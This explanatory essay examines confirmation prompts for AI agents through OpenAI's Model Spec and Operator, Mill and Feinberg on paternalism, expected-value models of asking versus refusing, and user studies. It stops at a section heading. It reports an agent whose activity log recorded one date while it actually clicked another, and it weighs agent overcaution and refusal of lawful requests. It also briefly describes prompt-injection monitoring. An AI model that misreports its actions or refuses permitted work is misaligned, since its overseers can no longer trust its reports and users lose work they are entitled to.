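# Warning and then complying: confirmation prompts as a middle path between obedience and refusal in AI agents

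## What it means for an agent to warn and then comply

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software, for example by opening web pages, running commands, sending messages or deleting files. Usually the user asks for a result and leaves the steps to the agent. Some of these requests are lawful but risky, and the user may not have noticed the risk. One way to handle them is warn-then-comply, in which the agent states the risk, waits, and carries out the action if the user confirms. In principle, this informs the user and leaves the decision to them. Its value in practice depends on how people respond to warnings.

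Suppose a user with an almost full mail account tells an agent to free storage by deleting an archive folder with eleven years of email. Most of the folder is receipts and newsletters, but it may hold the only copies of some documents, such as a signed lease and a few scanned family letters. The user owns the account and has every right to empty it, but may have forgotten about the lease.

The agent has roughly four ways to respond. It can delete the folder silently, delete it and then tell the user what it removed, warn the user and wait for confirmation, or refuse.

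Obeying and then reporting can work if the mail service keeps deleted messages for thirty days, because the user can read the report, remember the lease and recover it. If the deletion is permanent, the report comes too late to save the lease. Refusal protects the lease only until the user deletes the folder by hand, and it puts the agent's judgement in place of the user's on a matter that is plainly the user's business. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells models never to refuse unless a higher-ranking rule requires it. It compares a good assistant to a conscientious employee, who may push back politely but respects the user's final decision. Warning and waiting fits that description, though it interrupts the user.

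The archive is a useful example because the action is lawful and the risk falls mainly on the person who gives the order. That person's confirmation can be enough to justify going ahead. Confirmation counts for much less if the folder belongs to an employer, or if the user wants help with a fraud, because the people who would bear the loss haven't agreed to it. Even with the archive, a sister might have wanted those letters too, but hardly any action affects exactly one person.

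### The parts of a confirmation

A confirmation prompt is a message that halts an action until the user says yes or no. Designing one involves several decisions, each of which affects how much weight the user's answer deserves.

Either a developer's rule or the model's case-by-case judgement can trigger a confirmation prompt. A rule applies to a type of action, such as any deletion or any shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). It produces a permission prompt, which appears whether or not anyone has seen a particular risk. This is predictable, but the user gets the same prompt for deleting a stray screenshot as for deleting eleven years of mail. A model using its own judgement can skip the prompt for the screenshot, but it may also fail to ask before deleting something important, such as a lease. OpenAI's 2025 guidance says a model should lean towards asking before an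 action with serious consequences in some circumstances, including when the instruction seems at odds with what the user wants, when the user may have made a mistake (such as leaving out a "not"), or when the instruction may come from someone else, as when a user pastes in text without reading it closely.

A proper warning gives the user information that helps them decide whether to proceed. Before deleting an email archive, for example, an agent might say that 140 attachments in the folder are saved nowhere else on the user's drive, that one of them is a lease, and that the deletion is permanent. To write that, the agent must first look through the folder, which takes time and means reading private mail. "Delete the archive?" only repeats the user's instruction as a question. A stock sentence about possible data loss doesn't require this search, but it is true of every deletion, so the user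 learns very little from it about the one they requested. In OpenAI's sample exchange about clearing out a mailbox, the assistant points out that deleting and unsubscribing could be hard to undo, then offers to archive the old promotional emails instead and to show a list of newsletters before it unsubscribes from any.

The default answer matters most for people who are not paying attention. If pressing Enter means yes, a user who is typing when the prompt appears can approve a deletion by accident. In a chat there may be no button, so the agent has to interpret a reply like "fine, I just need the space". Under warn-then-comply, the agent has to treat no reply as a refusal.

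An agent that works overnight may ask for confirmation at one in the morning and get its answer at breakfast, after somebody has moved new mail into the folder. A time limit guards against such stale approvals. OpenAI's 2025 guidance gives every grant of authority a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms again. A designer can also add a short delay before the yes button works, so that users have time to read the prompt before they approve it.

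The scope of a user's approval may be the hardest part to define. A user who approves deleting the archive has presumably not approved wiping the same messages from a backup drive. It is less clear whether the approval extends to the next old folder. OpenAI's approach is to agree on a scope beforehand. In its example of a business trip to London, the assistant lists the flights, hotel and transfers, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit, and a single yes then covers every booking within those limits. Anything outside them needs new approval, even if it seems to benefit the user. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a limit on standing approval in the October 2026 version of the Model Spec. An agent that pays bills automatically should still ask before paying if the bank details have changed.

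Finally, someone has to decide what to record. A log entry that reads "approved, 09:14" doesn't show whether the user saw the word "lease". A record is more useful if it keeps the exact text of the warning, the user's answer, and the commands that followed. OpenAI suggests a structured entry for the agreed scope, with fields for permitted tools, latest time and maximum cost, which would let the platform check the agent's actions against it.

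### Two jobs for one question

A confirmation prompt can check that the agent understood the user, that the user understands the risk, or both. People often talk about these two checks as if they were the same.

Suppose the account has two folders, "Archive" and "Archive (family)", and the agent has selected the wrong one. The user knows which folder they meant, so the prompt only has to display the action accurately for them to catch the mistake. Now suppose the agent has selected the right folder, but the lease is in it. The user sees the name they expected and says yes, because they haven't looked inside for years. The agent can check the contents, but the prompt helps the user only if it mentions the lease.

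So a short, exact prompt can check the agent's understanding very well without checking the user's at all. Conversely, four sentences on irreplaceable documents may get the user to think hard about the lease but overlook the wrong folder name. The model that misread the instruction also writes the prompt. If it has taken the family folder for "the archive", it will write "the archive" in its question, which will look right to the user because it is the word they used. Including the folder's full name and a message count makes this mistake easier to spot.

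Studies of warnings don't all measure the same thing. A browser warning about a dangerous website tests only whether the user understands the risk, because nobody doubts which page the user asked for. When researchers plant an error in an agent's work and watch whether people stop it, they are mostly studying whether the agent did what those people wanted. A good result in one setting is weak evidence about the other.

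### Measuring what people do with warnings

An example shows how the basic measures relate. Suppose agents issue 200 warnings before deletions. In 150 cases, the deletion would do no harm. In 30, it would destroy the only copy of something, but the user, knowing this, would still rather free the space. In the remaining 20, the user would want to keep the data.

| What the deletion would do | Warnings | User turns back | User goes ahead |
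|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 150 | 15 | 135 |
| A loss the user would accept | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| A loss the user would not accept | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 200 | 30 | 170 |

The click-through rate is the share of warnings after which the user goes ahead anyway, here 170 out of 200, or 85 percent. Adherence is the share after which the user turns back, here 15 percent. A false alarm is a warning about an action that would have done no harm, and there are 150 of those. The catch rate is the share of unwanted actions that the user stops when prompted. Only the 20 deletions in the third row were unwanted, and users stopped 12 of them, or 60 percent.

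Only 8 of the 170 click-throughs were mistakes, a little under 5 percent, although a click-through rate of 85 percent may suggest that users were ignoring the warnings. Of the rest, 135 followed false alarms and 27 led to losses that the users would accept. The adherence rate also overstates how much the warnings helped, because 18 of the 30 users who turned back gave up a deletion they had good reason to want.

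The click-through rate also can't distinguish these users from careless ones. People who turned back at random 15 percent of the time would also have a click-through rate of 85 percent, but on average they would catch only 3 of the 20 unwanted deletions instead of 12. Anyone with the logs can count click-throughs, whereas measuring the catch rate requires knowing what each user would have wanted. Researchers can know this in an experiment by planting the unwanted action themselves, but in the field they mostly have to guess.

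Warnings can also lose their effect over time through habituation, the weakening of attention to a stimulus that repeats without consequence. Suppose the 200 warnings come in four successive batches of 50, each with five unwanted deletions. If users catch five in the first batch, then four, then two, then one, the total is still 12, but by the end the warning has nearly stopped working. Habituation could explain that decline, but so could later deletions that happened to be harder to judge. OpenAI raised the same concern in its 2025 guidance, which says that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could get users into the habit of approving everything. In people who supervise coding agents, this habit is called approval fatigue.

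### Operator's three levels of caution

OpenAI built confirmations into Operator, an agent that used a web browser for the user by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. The company released it as a research preview in January 2025. According to the release's safety report, the *Operator System Card* (2025), staff sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it.

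OpenAI's Operator was supposed to ask the user before taking actions such as finalizing purchases, sending emails or deleting calendar events. On certain websites, such as email services, it ran in a "watch mode" that required the user's supervision, and it paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. It declined some lawful tasks outright, including banking transactions and buying or selling stocks. OpenAI said Operator turned down high-risk tasks like banking because the product was at an early stage. Operator also refused illegal requests, under a separate policy.

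Deleting the email archive would probably have triggered two of these safeguards, watch mode because of the site and a confirmation because of the deletion. In a similar sample published by OpenAI, a user asks Operator to delete all the emails under a label for notifications from the code-hosting site GitHub. Operator selects them, says it is about to delete them, and asks whether to proceed. The user can check that these are the right emails, but Operator doesn't mention what is in them or whether the user could get them back.

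That is consistent with OpenAI's purpose for confirmations, which was to protect against the model's own mistakes. The company ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users and found 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date, which a user could catch by checking the recipient or the date.

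OpenAI says confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90 percent. In the company's test, the model asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the cases that called for it, but protection also depends on how the user answers. If users had caught 60 percent of the mistakes they were asked about, as in the made-up example, confirmations would have stopped about 55 percent of all mistakes (0.92 × 0.60).

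Operator also had a monitor for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or an email to take over an agent. When the monitor flagged a screen, it paused the work and the user had to decide whether to resume. In testing, it flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, about a third of one percent. Agents go through many screens, so even this low rate could produce many false alarms. If one screen in 10,000 held a real attack, users would see about 34 false alarms for every real one.

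### What OpenAI now asks of its models

OpenAI announced the current Model Spec on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to the archive. Under that passage, a model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help the user reflect, for instance before sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

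The same revision changed the control of side effects from a fixed rule to a default that users can explicitly override. Under the revised text, a user can therefore tell the model to stop asking about deletions, though Mowshowitz relays an assessment that the change makes no practical difference. Before the revision, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had already described avoiding irreversible actions as something a model should weigh against finishing the task quickly and effectively. OpenAI added that its production models did not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

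## Theory: informed choice and the cost of asking

OpenAI's advice to point out consequences the user has overlooked, and then leave the decision to the user, has a precedent in *On Liberty* (1859) by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill considers a person who is about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn them, he writes, an officer or a passer-by may seize them and turn them back. He argues that this hardly infringes their liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the person does not want to fall into the river.

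Mill allows much less interference when the harm is possible but not certain. Only the traveller can then judge whether the reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn them but not hold them back by force. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to think clearly.

Deleting the email archive might cause harm, but the harm isn't certain. The folder may hold the only copy of the lease, but the lease may have expired years ago, and only the user knows how badly they need the space. On Mill's view, the agent should mention the lease and then delete the folder if the user still wants it gone. Mill also argues that the law may require a label on poison, since no buyer could wish not to know that it is poisonous. He thinks requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase would go too far, because it would always add expense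 and would sometimes prevent people with a legitimate use for the poison from getting it.

### Soft paternalism

The philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, generalized Mill's remarks into a rule. The state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when the state must step in briefly to find out whether it is voluntary. Philosophers call this soft paternalism. Hard paternalists think it is sometimes right to stop people who know the danger and accept it.

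The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* has a version of the bridge case in which nobody can explain the danger to the traveller because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back until someone found out whether he knew the bridge was dangerous. If he knew and still wanted to cross, the soft paternalist would have to let him.

For Feinberg, a choice is fully voluntary when the person knows all the relevant facts and is under no coercive pressure. Misinformation, compulsion, impetuousness, alcohol and immature reasoning all make it less voluntary. In an extreme case, someone who sprinkles arsenic on scrambled eggs, believing it is salt, hasn't chosen to eat arsenic at all. A user who asks an agent to delete a folder of old newsletters, having forgotten that the lease is also in it, is in a milder version of that position, because they have chosen to delete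 the newsletters but not the lease.

Most choices are neither fully voluntary nor fully involuntary, and Feinberg doesn't think that every defect in voluntariness justifies interference. He would protect even a choice that is far from voluntary unless there is good reason to think it dangerous. A drunk person, for example, may walk home along a safe road. An agent that followed this rule would delete a stray screenshot without asking, however distracted the user seemed.

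Feinberg also says the stop should establish whether the choice is really the person's own, not whether it is wise. This is a useful test for the wording of a confirmation prompt. "This folder has the only copy of your lease. Delete it anyway?" checks that the user knows it is the only copy, whereas "Are you sure this is a good idea?" invites them to defend a decision they don't have to justify to anyone.

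Some philosophers think Feinberg concedes too much to paternalism. Richard Arneson, in *Mill versus Paternalism*, calls Feinberg's rule a very severe hedging of the absolute ban on paternalism that Mill had in mind. Whoever decides how voluntary a choice must be can set the standard so high that hardly any choice passes, and an agent that keeps finding the user's answers insufficiently informed is in effect refusing. Feinberg's later position gives some protection against this. As Arneson describes it in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, once a choice is voluntary enough, harm to the person who makes it is never a good reason for a criminal ban. Warn-then-comply can set a similar limit by having the agent give one proper warning and then act on the user's answer.

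### When the agent does the deed itself

Mill's traveller crosses the bridge without help. A user who gives an order to an agent is more like a traveller who asks a porter to carry them over, and it isn't obvious that what Mill says about the traveller also applies to the porter.

Part of this theory carries over fairly easily to AI agents. Feinberg's restatement of Mill's central claim covers both what competent adults choose to do and what they consent to have another person do. People don't lose the right to choose just because someone else carries out the choice. The law does set limits. Feinberg notes that a victim's free consent is no defence to a charge of homicide or mayhem, but losing an old mail folder is far less serious than either.

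A porter could still refuse to cross, since the bridge might collapse under both of them. That reason doesn't apply to software, though the company behind the agent may have other reasons to decline, such as reputation or legal exposure. If the agent declines purely for the user's good, the refusal begins to look paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts omissions as paternalism when they interfere with someone's liberty or autonomy, without consent, for that person's benefit. It calls the interference condition the trickiest of the three. A refusal takes very little liberty from a user who can delete the folder by hand in a minute, but much more from someone who can't easily use a screen and relies on the agent for everything.

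Feinberg's example of a doctor and a patient helps here because the doctor, too, has to take part. The patient asks for a drug, and the doctor replies that it will harm him. If the patient says the drug is harmless, he is mistaken about a medical fact, and the state rightly backs the doctor. If he says he wants the harm, the choice is odd enough to justify checking his state of mind. If he says the pleasure is worth the risk, Feinberg finds the case troublesome, but doubts that the state may overrule the patient unless the risk is so unreasonable that he may not be choosing freely.

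An agent can get the same range of answers. "I know about the lease, I moved out in 2019" settles the matter. "Go ahead, there's nothing important in there" also gives permission, but it shows that the user didn't take in the warning, so the agent has good reason to name the file again before deleting anything. A "Yes" button would record both answers identically.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes treating conversational agents, or the companies that deploy them, as fiduciaries, meaning advisers with a duty to put the client's interests first. Under this proposal, an agent could refuse egregious acts, such as illegal or highly unethical ones, but would still give a user information about vaping, even though vaping is bad for them. The paper concedes that it is hard to separate harms a fiduciary should prevent from those it should leave to the client. Its example concerns information,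 which the user can ignore, whereas an agent that deletes a mail folder carries out the act itself. Still, lawfully deleting one's own mail could hardly count as egregious, so a fiduciary agent would presumably warn the user and then comply.

In other respects the agent's position is easier than that of the officer at the bridge. It can hold off on acting, without having to grab anyone. It also nearly always has time to warn the user, so Mill's justification for force, that there is no time to warn, rarely applies. The main exception is an agent that works while its user sleeps, and even then it can usually wait until morning.

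Unlike the officer, the agent may have misread its instructions. Mill's argument doesn't cover a prompt that checks for this, and respect for the user's autonomy is no reason to object to one.

### Pressure, blame and the worth of a click

Warnings can also wear people down. Mill's argument about taxes on alcohol applies here. He writes that every increase in cost is a prohibition for those who can't afford it and a penalty for those who can, so a tax meant only to make drink harder to get differs from a ban only in degree. A confirmation prompt takes a few seconds of the user's attention. If an agent asks about the same deletion four times and the user gives up at the fourth, the extra prompts have acted as a tax without giving the user any new information.

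Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that even a good reason, offered once, can be paternalistic when the speaker offers it out of distrust in the other person's ability to recognise or weigh reasons about their own good. Such advice can be insulting and intrusive. Bondy (2024) replies that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is so in a narrower sense, as interference in someone's inquiry for the sake of that person's knowledge.

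Tsai's objection seems to apply more to warnings that urge caution than to warnings that supply a fact. Telling a user that deletion is a serious step, and that they should think carefully, implies that they don't think carefully. If the agent instead tells them that the folder contains a lease, it implies only that they haven't looked in it lately, which doesn't call their judgement into question.

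Feinberg would allow much more repetition. To ensure that smokers choose freely, he would have the state confront them with the medical facts continually and without softening the details, and he might even allow it to tax smoking. But a government addresses millions of people and can't tell which ones already know the facts. An agent can record that it told this user about the lease on Tuesday, so it doesn't need to repeat the warning unless something has changed, such as a new file in the folder.

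Another objection is that confirmation prompts can shift blame to the user. Once a log shows that the user approved a deletion, the company that runs the agent can point to the log. The company therefore has an incentive to ask about everything, since each prompt costs it almost nothing and may move some liability onto the user. Slavkovik, Fisher and colleagues (2026) see a related problem in machines that refuse. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, they argue that such machines need to justify a refusal and let people override it, and that somebody must carefully track how liability moves when they do.

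Mill's proposal for regulating poison sales suggests part of an answer. He would have the seller keep a register of the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity sold, and the buyer's stated purpose. He calls this "preappointed evidence", a term he takes from Jeremy Bentham. It barely inconveniences honest buyers but makes it much harder to misuse the poison without detection. A good record of a confirmation would bind the company as well as the user. If the warning left out the lease, the record would show that the user never accepted that risk. This limits the risk that a yes can transfer to the user, but it does little about the company's incentive to ask too often, because the extra prompts burden only the user.

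The most damaging objection to confirmation prompts is that a click isn't informed consent. People approve prompts while thinking about something else, and by Feinberg's standard a choice made without knowing what the prompt said is not very voluntary. Feinberg would probably reply that voluntariness comes in degrees, and that more dangerous choices require stronger evidence of it. In his example of a man about to chop off his own hand, a tribunal has to establish that the man is calm and competent before anyone lets him proceed. Similarly, an agent could accept a click before deleting a stray screenshot, but require the user to type the folder's name before deleting eleven years of mail.

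How much a confirmation prompt helps depends on how people respond to it. A yes is good evidence of an informed choice if nearly everyone who would object to the deletion notices the warning and says no, but weak evidence if hardly anyone does. The share of objectors who notice and say no is the catch rate, which can be used in a simple calculation.

### A model of the cost of asking

Feinberg lists five considerations for someone deciding whether to take a risk. They are the probability of harm, its seriousness, the probability of reaching the goal, the value of the goal, and whether there is a less risky way to get there. He calls the fourth "the intimately personal factor" because outsiders find it so hard to judge. A model of an agent's choice needs similar quantities, plus some for the prompt itself:

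- p is the chance that the user, if informed, would not want the action.
- L is the loss if an unwanted action runs.
- B is the benefit if a wanted action runs.
- c is what the prompt costs the user in time and attention.
- d is the catch rate.
- w is the chance that the prompt makes the user drop an action they did want.

Here p leaves out losses that the user would accept.

If the agent obeys silently, the user gains B when they wanted the action and loses L when they didn't. If it asks first, the user still gains B unless the prompt deters them from an action they wanted, loses L only if they approve one they didn't want, and has the inconvenience of answering the prompt every time. Suppose for now that refusal changes nothing and so has a value of zero.

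The email archive example uses invented values of p = 0.02, L = 500, B = 5, c = 0.2 and w = 0.02. Losing something the user would want to keep costs $500, freeing the space is worth $5, and answering the prompt costs 20 cents, or about half a minute for someone who values an hour at $24. L assumes that the deletion is permanent, and an undo period would shrink it. The table gives results for a catch rate of 60 percent, as in the earlier example of 200 warnings, and for one of 13.6 percent, which comes from an experiment with people supervising AI agents.

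| Response | Expected value | At d = 0.6 | At d = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey silently | (1 − p)B − pL | −5.1 | −5.1 |
| Ask first | (1 − p)(1 − w)B − p(1 − d)L − c | about +0.6 | about −4.0 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a hypothetical group of 100 users with the same request, two would regret the deletion and 98 would not. If the agent deletes without asking, the 98 gain a total of $490 and the other two lose a total of $1,000, for a net loss of $510. Asking costs $20 in prompts and deters about two of the 98, which reduces their total gain to about $480. If the warning stops 60 percent of the regrettable deletions, the expected loss from the rest is $400, and the group comes out about $60 ahead. If it stops only 13.6 percent, the expected loss is $864, and the group ends up about $404 behind.

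Subtracting the first formula from the second shows when asking beats silent obedience:

pdL > (1 − p)wB + c

The left side is the loss that the prompt prevents. The right side is the benefit lost when the prompt scares people out of going ahead, plus the burden of answering it. For the archive, the inequality becomes 10d > 0.298, so asking is better if users catch at least 3 percent of the deletions they would regret. When the possible loss is a hundred times the benefit, even a poor prompt is better than none.

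Asking beats refusal under a much stricter condition:

d > 1 − [(1 − p)(1 − w)B − c] / pL

With the same figures, d has to exceed about 0.54. A prompt that catches 60 percent is just above this threshold, and one that catches 13.6 percent is far below it. In the second case, the agent would do better to refuse, provided that refusal is worth zero.

The figures also show how much the agent learns when a user clicks yes. Before the prompt, there is a 2 percent chance that the user would regret the deletion. If users catch 60 percent of the deletions they would regret, a yes lowers that chance to about 0.8 percent. If they catch 13.6 percent, a yes lowers it only to about 1.8 percent, so the agent learns very little.

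The model treats each prompt as independent of the others, which makes frequent asking look better than it is. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which describes a system for routing each action to execution, a question or refusal, cites long-standing research linking large numbers of confirmation prompts to alarm fatigue. If each extra prompt makes users a little less attentive, c should include the lost attention to every later prompt as well as the half minute spent on the current one.

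*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a formula for choosing whether to stay silent, ask, assist or act. It subtracts separate amounts for interrupting the user, questioning them, mistakes and their repair, and loss of privacy. The privacy term applies to the archive, since the agent has to read the mail before it can write a specific warning.

### What refusal costs

After a refusal, some users will delete the folder by hand, and if the agent gave no reason they will do it without a warning. Let h be the chance of this, and let r be the cost to the user of being overruled. Refusal is then worth

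h[(1 − p)B − pL] − r

With the archive's figures this is −5.1h − r, and asking beats refusal when d > 0.54 − 0.51h − 0.1r. With r at zero, the catch rate needed drops from 54 percent to about 28 percent if half of the refused users delete the folder themselves. If they all do, it drops to 3 percent, the same threshold as for silent obedience, because refusal then leads to the same deletions with extra work for the user. At a catch rate of 13.6 percent, asking beats refusal if more than about four in five refused users would delete the folder by hand.

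An agent that refuses can explain why. If it mentions the lease, users who then delete the folder have had the same warning a prompt would have given them, but they have to do the work themselves. Such a refusal resembles a confirmation prompt with a high c. It may also have a higher d, since opening the folder gives the user another chance to notice what is in it.

The value of r is harder to estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that whether paternalism does more good than harm depends on what counts as good for a person. If only things like money and health count, r is close to zero for a mail folder. If making one's own decisions also counts, r may be substantial. Mill thought that a person's own way of arranging their life was best simply because it was their own. Followers of Kant often object to putting a number on r at all, because they think overruling competent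 adults for their own good fails to respect them as rational agents.

This disagreement matters most when the danger is great. Suppose the agent has found the lease and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the user would regret the deletion, and that the specific warning stops 90 percent of the deletions the user would regret. If the user still says yes, the chance of regret is about 9 percent, and 9 percent of $500 is $45, much more than the $5 benefit. If refusal costs nothing, then by this arithmetic the agent should refuse even after the user has read the warning and confirmed. Mill would disagree, because on his view the size of the danger affects how urgently one should warn, but the decision still belongs to the person who takes the risk.

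One solution is to treat some rights as constraints that no expected benefit can outweigh. *Proactive Service Agents* does this for permission to act, because if authorization were just another penalty in the sum, a large enough benefit would let an agent act without it. The user's right to go ahead could be treated the same way. For lawful actions whose risk falls on the user, the agent would then only have to choose between asking and obeying. For the archive, asking is better than obeying at any catch rate above 3 percent.

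### Horvitz's thresholds

Computer scientists worked out a similar comparison long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read incoming email and offered, unprompted, to put meetings in the user's calendar. A classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted help. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

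Horvitz uses expected utility to choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. Each response has one value if the user wants the service and another if they don't, so its expected value is a straight line when plotted against the probability that they want it. The best response at any probability is the one with the highest line. That is acting when the user almost certainly wants the service, and doing nothing when they almost certainly don't. Asking is usually less valuable than acting if the user wants the service but less harmful if they don't, so its line is flatter and can be the highest in the middle. When it is, there is one threshold between doing nothing and asking, and another between asking and acting.

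The cost model has the same structure, with refusal in place of doing nothing. For the archive, with a catch rate of 60 percent, the agent should obey silently if the chance of regret is below about 0.1 percent, ask if it is between 0.1 and 2.3 percent, and refuse above that, as long as refusal costs nothing. With a catch rate of 13.6 percent, the range for asking shrinks to roughly 0.4 to 1.1 percent. Below a catch rate of about 6 percent, asking is not the best response at any level of risk.

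Horvitz assigns a single value to asking a user who doesn't want the service, so his analysis doesn't separately account for a user who says yes by accident. That was reasonable for LookOut, because the worst result of a wrong answer was an unwanted calendar window that the user could close. But for a permanent deletion, nearly all of the expected harm from asking comes from wrong answers.

The thresholds also depend on the user's situation. Horvitz notes that unwanted help is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the probability needed before the program should act. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the probability needed. LookOut let users set the thresholds, and it waited longer for an answer when it calculated a higher probability that they wanted the service. If no answer came, it made an apologetic gesture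 and disappeared.

An agent may also be able to find the answer without asking anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that is stuck on a task and can either search for the missing information or ask a busy person. Searching is worthwhile as long as its chance of success, multiplied by the saving in the person's time and the expected wait, exceeds the cost of one more search. In a worked example, the agent asks at once if submitting a question costs up to 1.5 units, after three failed searches if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60. Once the agent has asked, the submission cost can't be recovered, so it keeps searching while it waits, until five searches have failed.

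For the archive, this suggests that the agent should check whether the lease is also saved on the user's drive before mentioning it. If there is a copy, p falls and the prompt may be unnecessary. But the agent can't find out by searching whether the user still cares about the family letters, so it eventually has to ask about those.

### When to check a long task

The models so far concern a single action. An agent that fills a shopping cart or edits a picture takes many steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies how often such an agent should stop and ask the user to confirm its progress.

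Zhou and colleagues began by watching eight people use three real agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One of the seven also said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step. When the result looked wrong, people usually went back to the start and read through the steps until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Zhou and colleagues call this pattern confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo.

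The most common error in these sessions was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one case, the activity list recorded that the agent had clicked July 4 as the start date of a trip, but the screenshot showed July 9. A confirmation prompt based on the agent's report would have displayed the correct date, July 4, and the user would have unknowingly approved a trip starting on July 9.

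The model by Zhou and colleagues looks for the checkpoints that minimise the total time the user needs to get a correct result. Each step has some probability of going right, and after one error everything that follows counts as wrong. Suppose the user has verified the work up to step i and the next check comes after step j. If every step takes equally long, the expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = C + S × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [(m − i)D + K + (j − m + 1)R + V(m − 1)]

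C is the time to confirm, S is the chance that all the steps since i are right, and V(j) is the shortest expected time from j to the end. The sum runs over every step m at which the first error could have happened, weighted by its probability F(m). For each m, the user spends time D on each step they inspect and K on explaining the correction, the agent spends R on each step it redoes, and work resumes from the last good step.

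In a simulation of image editing, Zhou and colleagues set confirmation at 10 seconds, diagnosis at 3 seconds a step and redoing at 10 seconds a step. If the user checks after step 4 and the first error was in step 3, the user spends 10 seconds confirming and 9 inspecting three steps, and waits 20 seconds while the agent redoes steps 3 and 4. Explaining the mistake takes additional time, K. The algorithm starts from the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from every position. K doesn't affect the schedule, because someone has to explain each error no matter when it is found.

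The schedules place checks closer together around steps that often fail, and farther apart when confirming takes longer or when errors are quick to find and the work is quick to redo.

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues recruited 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent in three tasks: a shopping cart, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. The agent worked at a fixed speed and made planted errors taken from failures of real agents. The checkpoint schedule assumed success rates of 87.5 to 93 percent per step, which gives the agent roughly a one-in-three chance of finishing any of the tasks without a mistake. Each person did every task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. They also did one trial with no error, so they couldn't count on finding one.

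Checkpoints cut average task time by 13.54 percent, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. The reduction was 17.44 percent for shopping, 15.64 percent for Overcooked and 7.46 percent for image editing. It depended heavily on where the error was. With checkpoints, tasks with early errors took about 29 percent less time, those with errors in the middle about 2 percent less, and those with late errors 4.5 percent more. People confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38 percent less time because they had fewer steps to review.

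Of the 48 participants, 39 (81 percent) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. Most (77 percent) disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. Some wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed trivial, such as filling a shopping cart, although agents often failed at this.

This is decent evidence that people will accept interruptions that save them work, but much weaker evidence about warnings. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and six of the seven trials contained an error, so participants had every reason to stay alert. Someone whose agent goes wrong once in 200 tasks has much less reason to. Zhou and colleagues also tested their schedule with people only against the least frequent checking possible, and relied on simulations for other schedules. In those simulations, too few checks led to a lot of repeated work, too many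 wasted time on confirmations, and their schedule did slightly better than the best random one.

The model also assumes that users catch every error when they check, which is a catch rate of 100 percent in the cost model. But the eight people in the first study missed an error in 5 of their 40 trials.

The model accounts only for time, so it is a poor guide to rare and permanent losses. As the agent becomes more reliable, the schedule drops checkpoints, and at 99 percent reliability per step it leaves a 16-step task with a single check at the end. Such a task would still go wrong about 15 percent of the time. That is acceptable for a shopping cart, since the user can fix the cart before paying. But if the third step permanently deletes a mail folder, the check comes thirteen steps after the deletion. Zhou and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest adding money, emotional strain and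 risk to the model. They also suggest studying mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

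## Field records: what people do when a browser warns them

The calculations so far used one invented catch rate and one from a single experiment. Web browsers provide a much larger record of how people respond to warnings. Since the 2000s, they have used the same warn-then-comply approach as in the mail folder example. They stop before opening a page that looks dangerous, describe the danger and let the user continue anyway.

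Browsers have three main warnings of this kind. A malware warning appears before a site that may infect the computer, sometimes as soon as the page opens. A phishing warning appears before a site that tries to trick people, usually into giving up their passwords. Chrome and Firefox base these two warnings on Google's Safe Browsing list, which very rarely includes a site by mistake. A certificate warning, or SSL warning (after an early encryption protocol), appears when the browser can't confirm that it has a private connection to the real site. The browser usually can't tell whether the cause is an attacker intercepting traffic on airport Wi-Fi or a site owner who let a certificate expire.

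In 2013, all of these warnings filled the whole page. Firefox users could get past a malware or phishing warning with one click on "Ignore this warning", while Chrome users had to click "Advanced" and then "Proceed at your own risk". For certificate warnings, Chrome required one click and Firefox required three, the last in a separate dialog box.

*Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) explains why Google didn't block malware sites outright. A determined user might switch off Safe Browsing to reach the site and then have no protection anywhere else. Others would open the site in a browser that doesn't block it, perhaps without learning of the risk. The cost model allowed for this kind of workaround with h, the chance that a refused user deletes the folder by hand. Switching off Safe Browsing is worse because the user also loses every later warning.

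### Twenty-five million warnings

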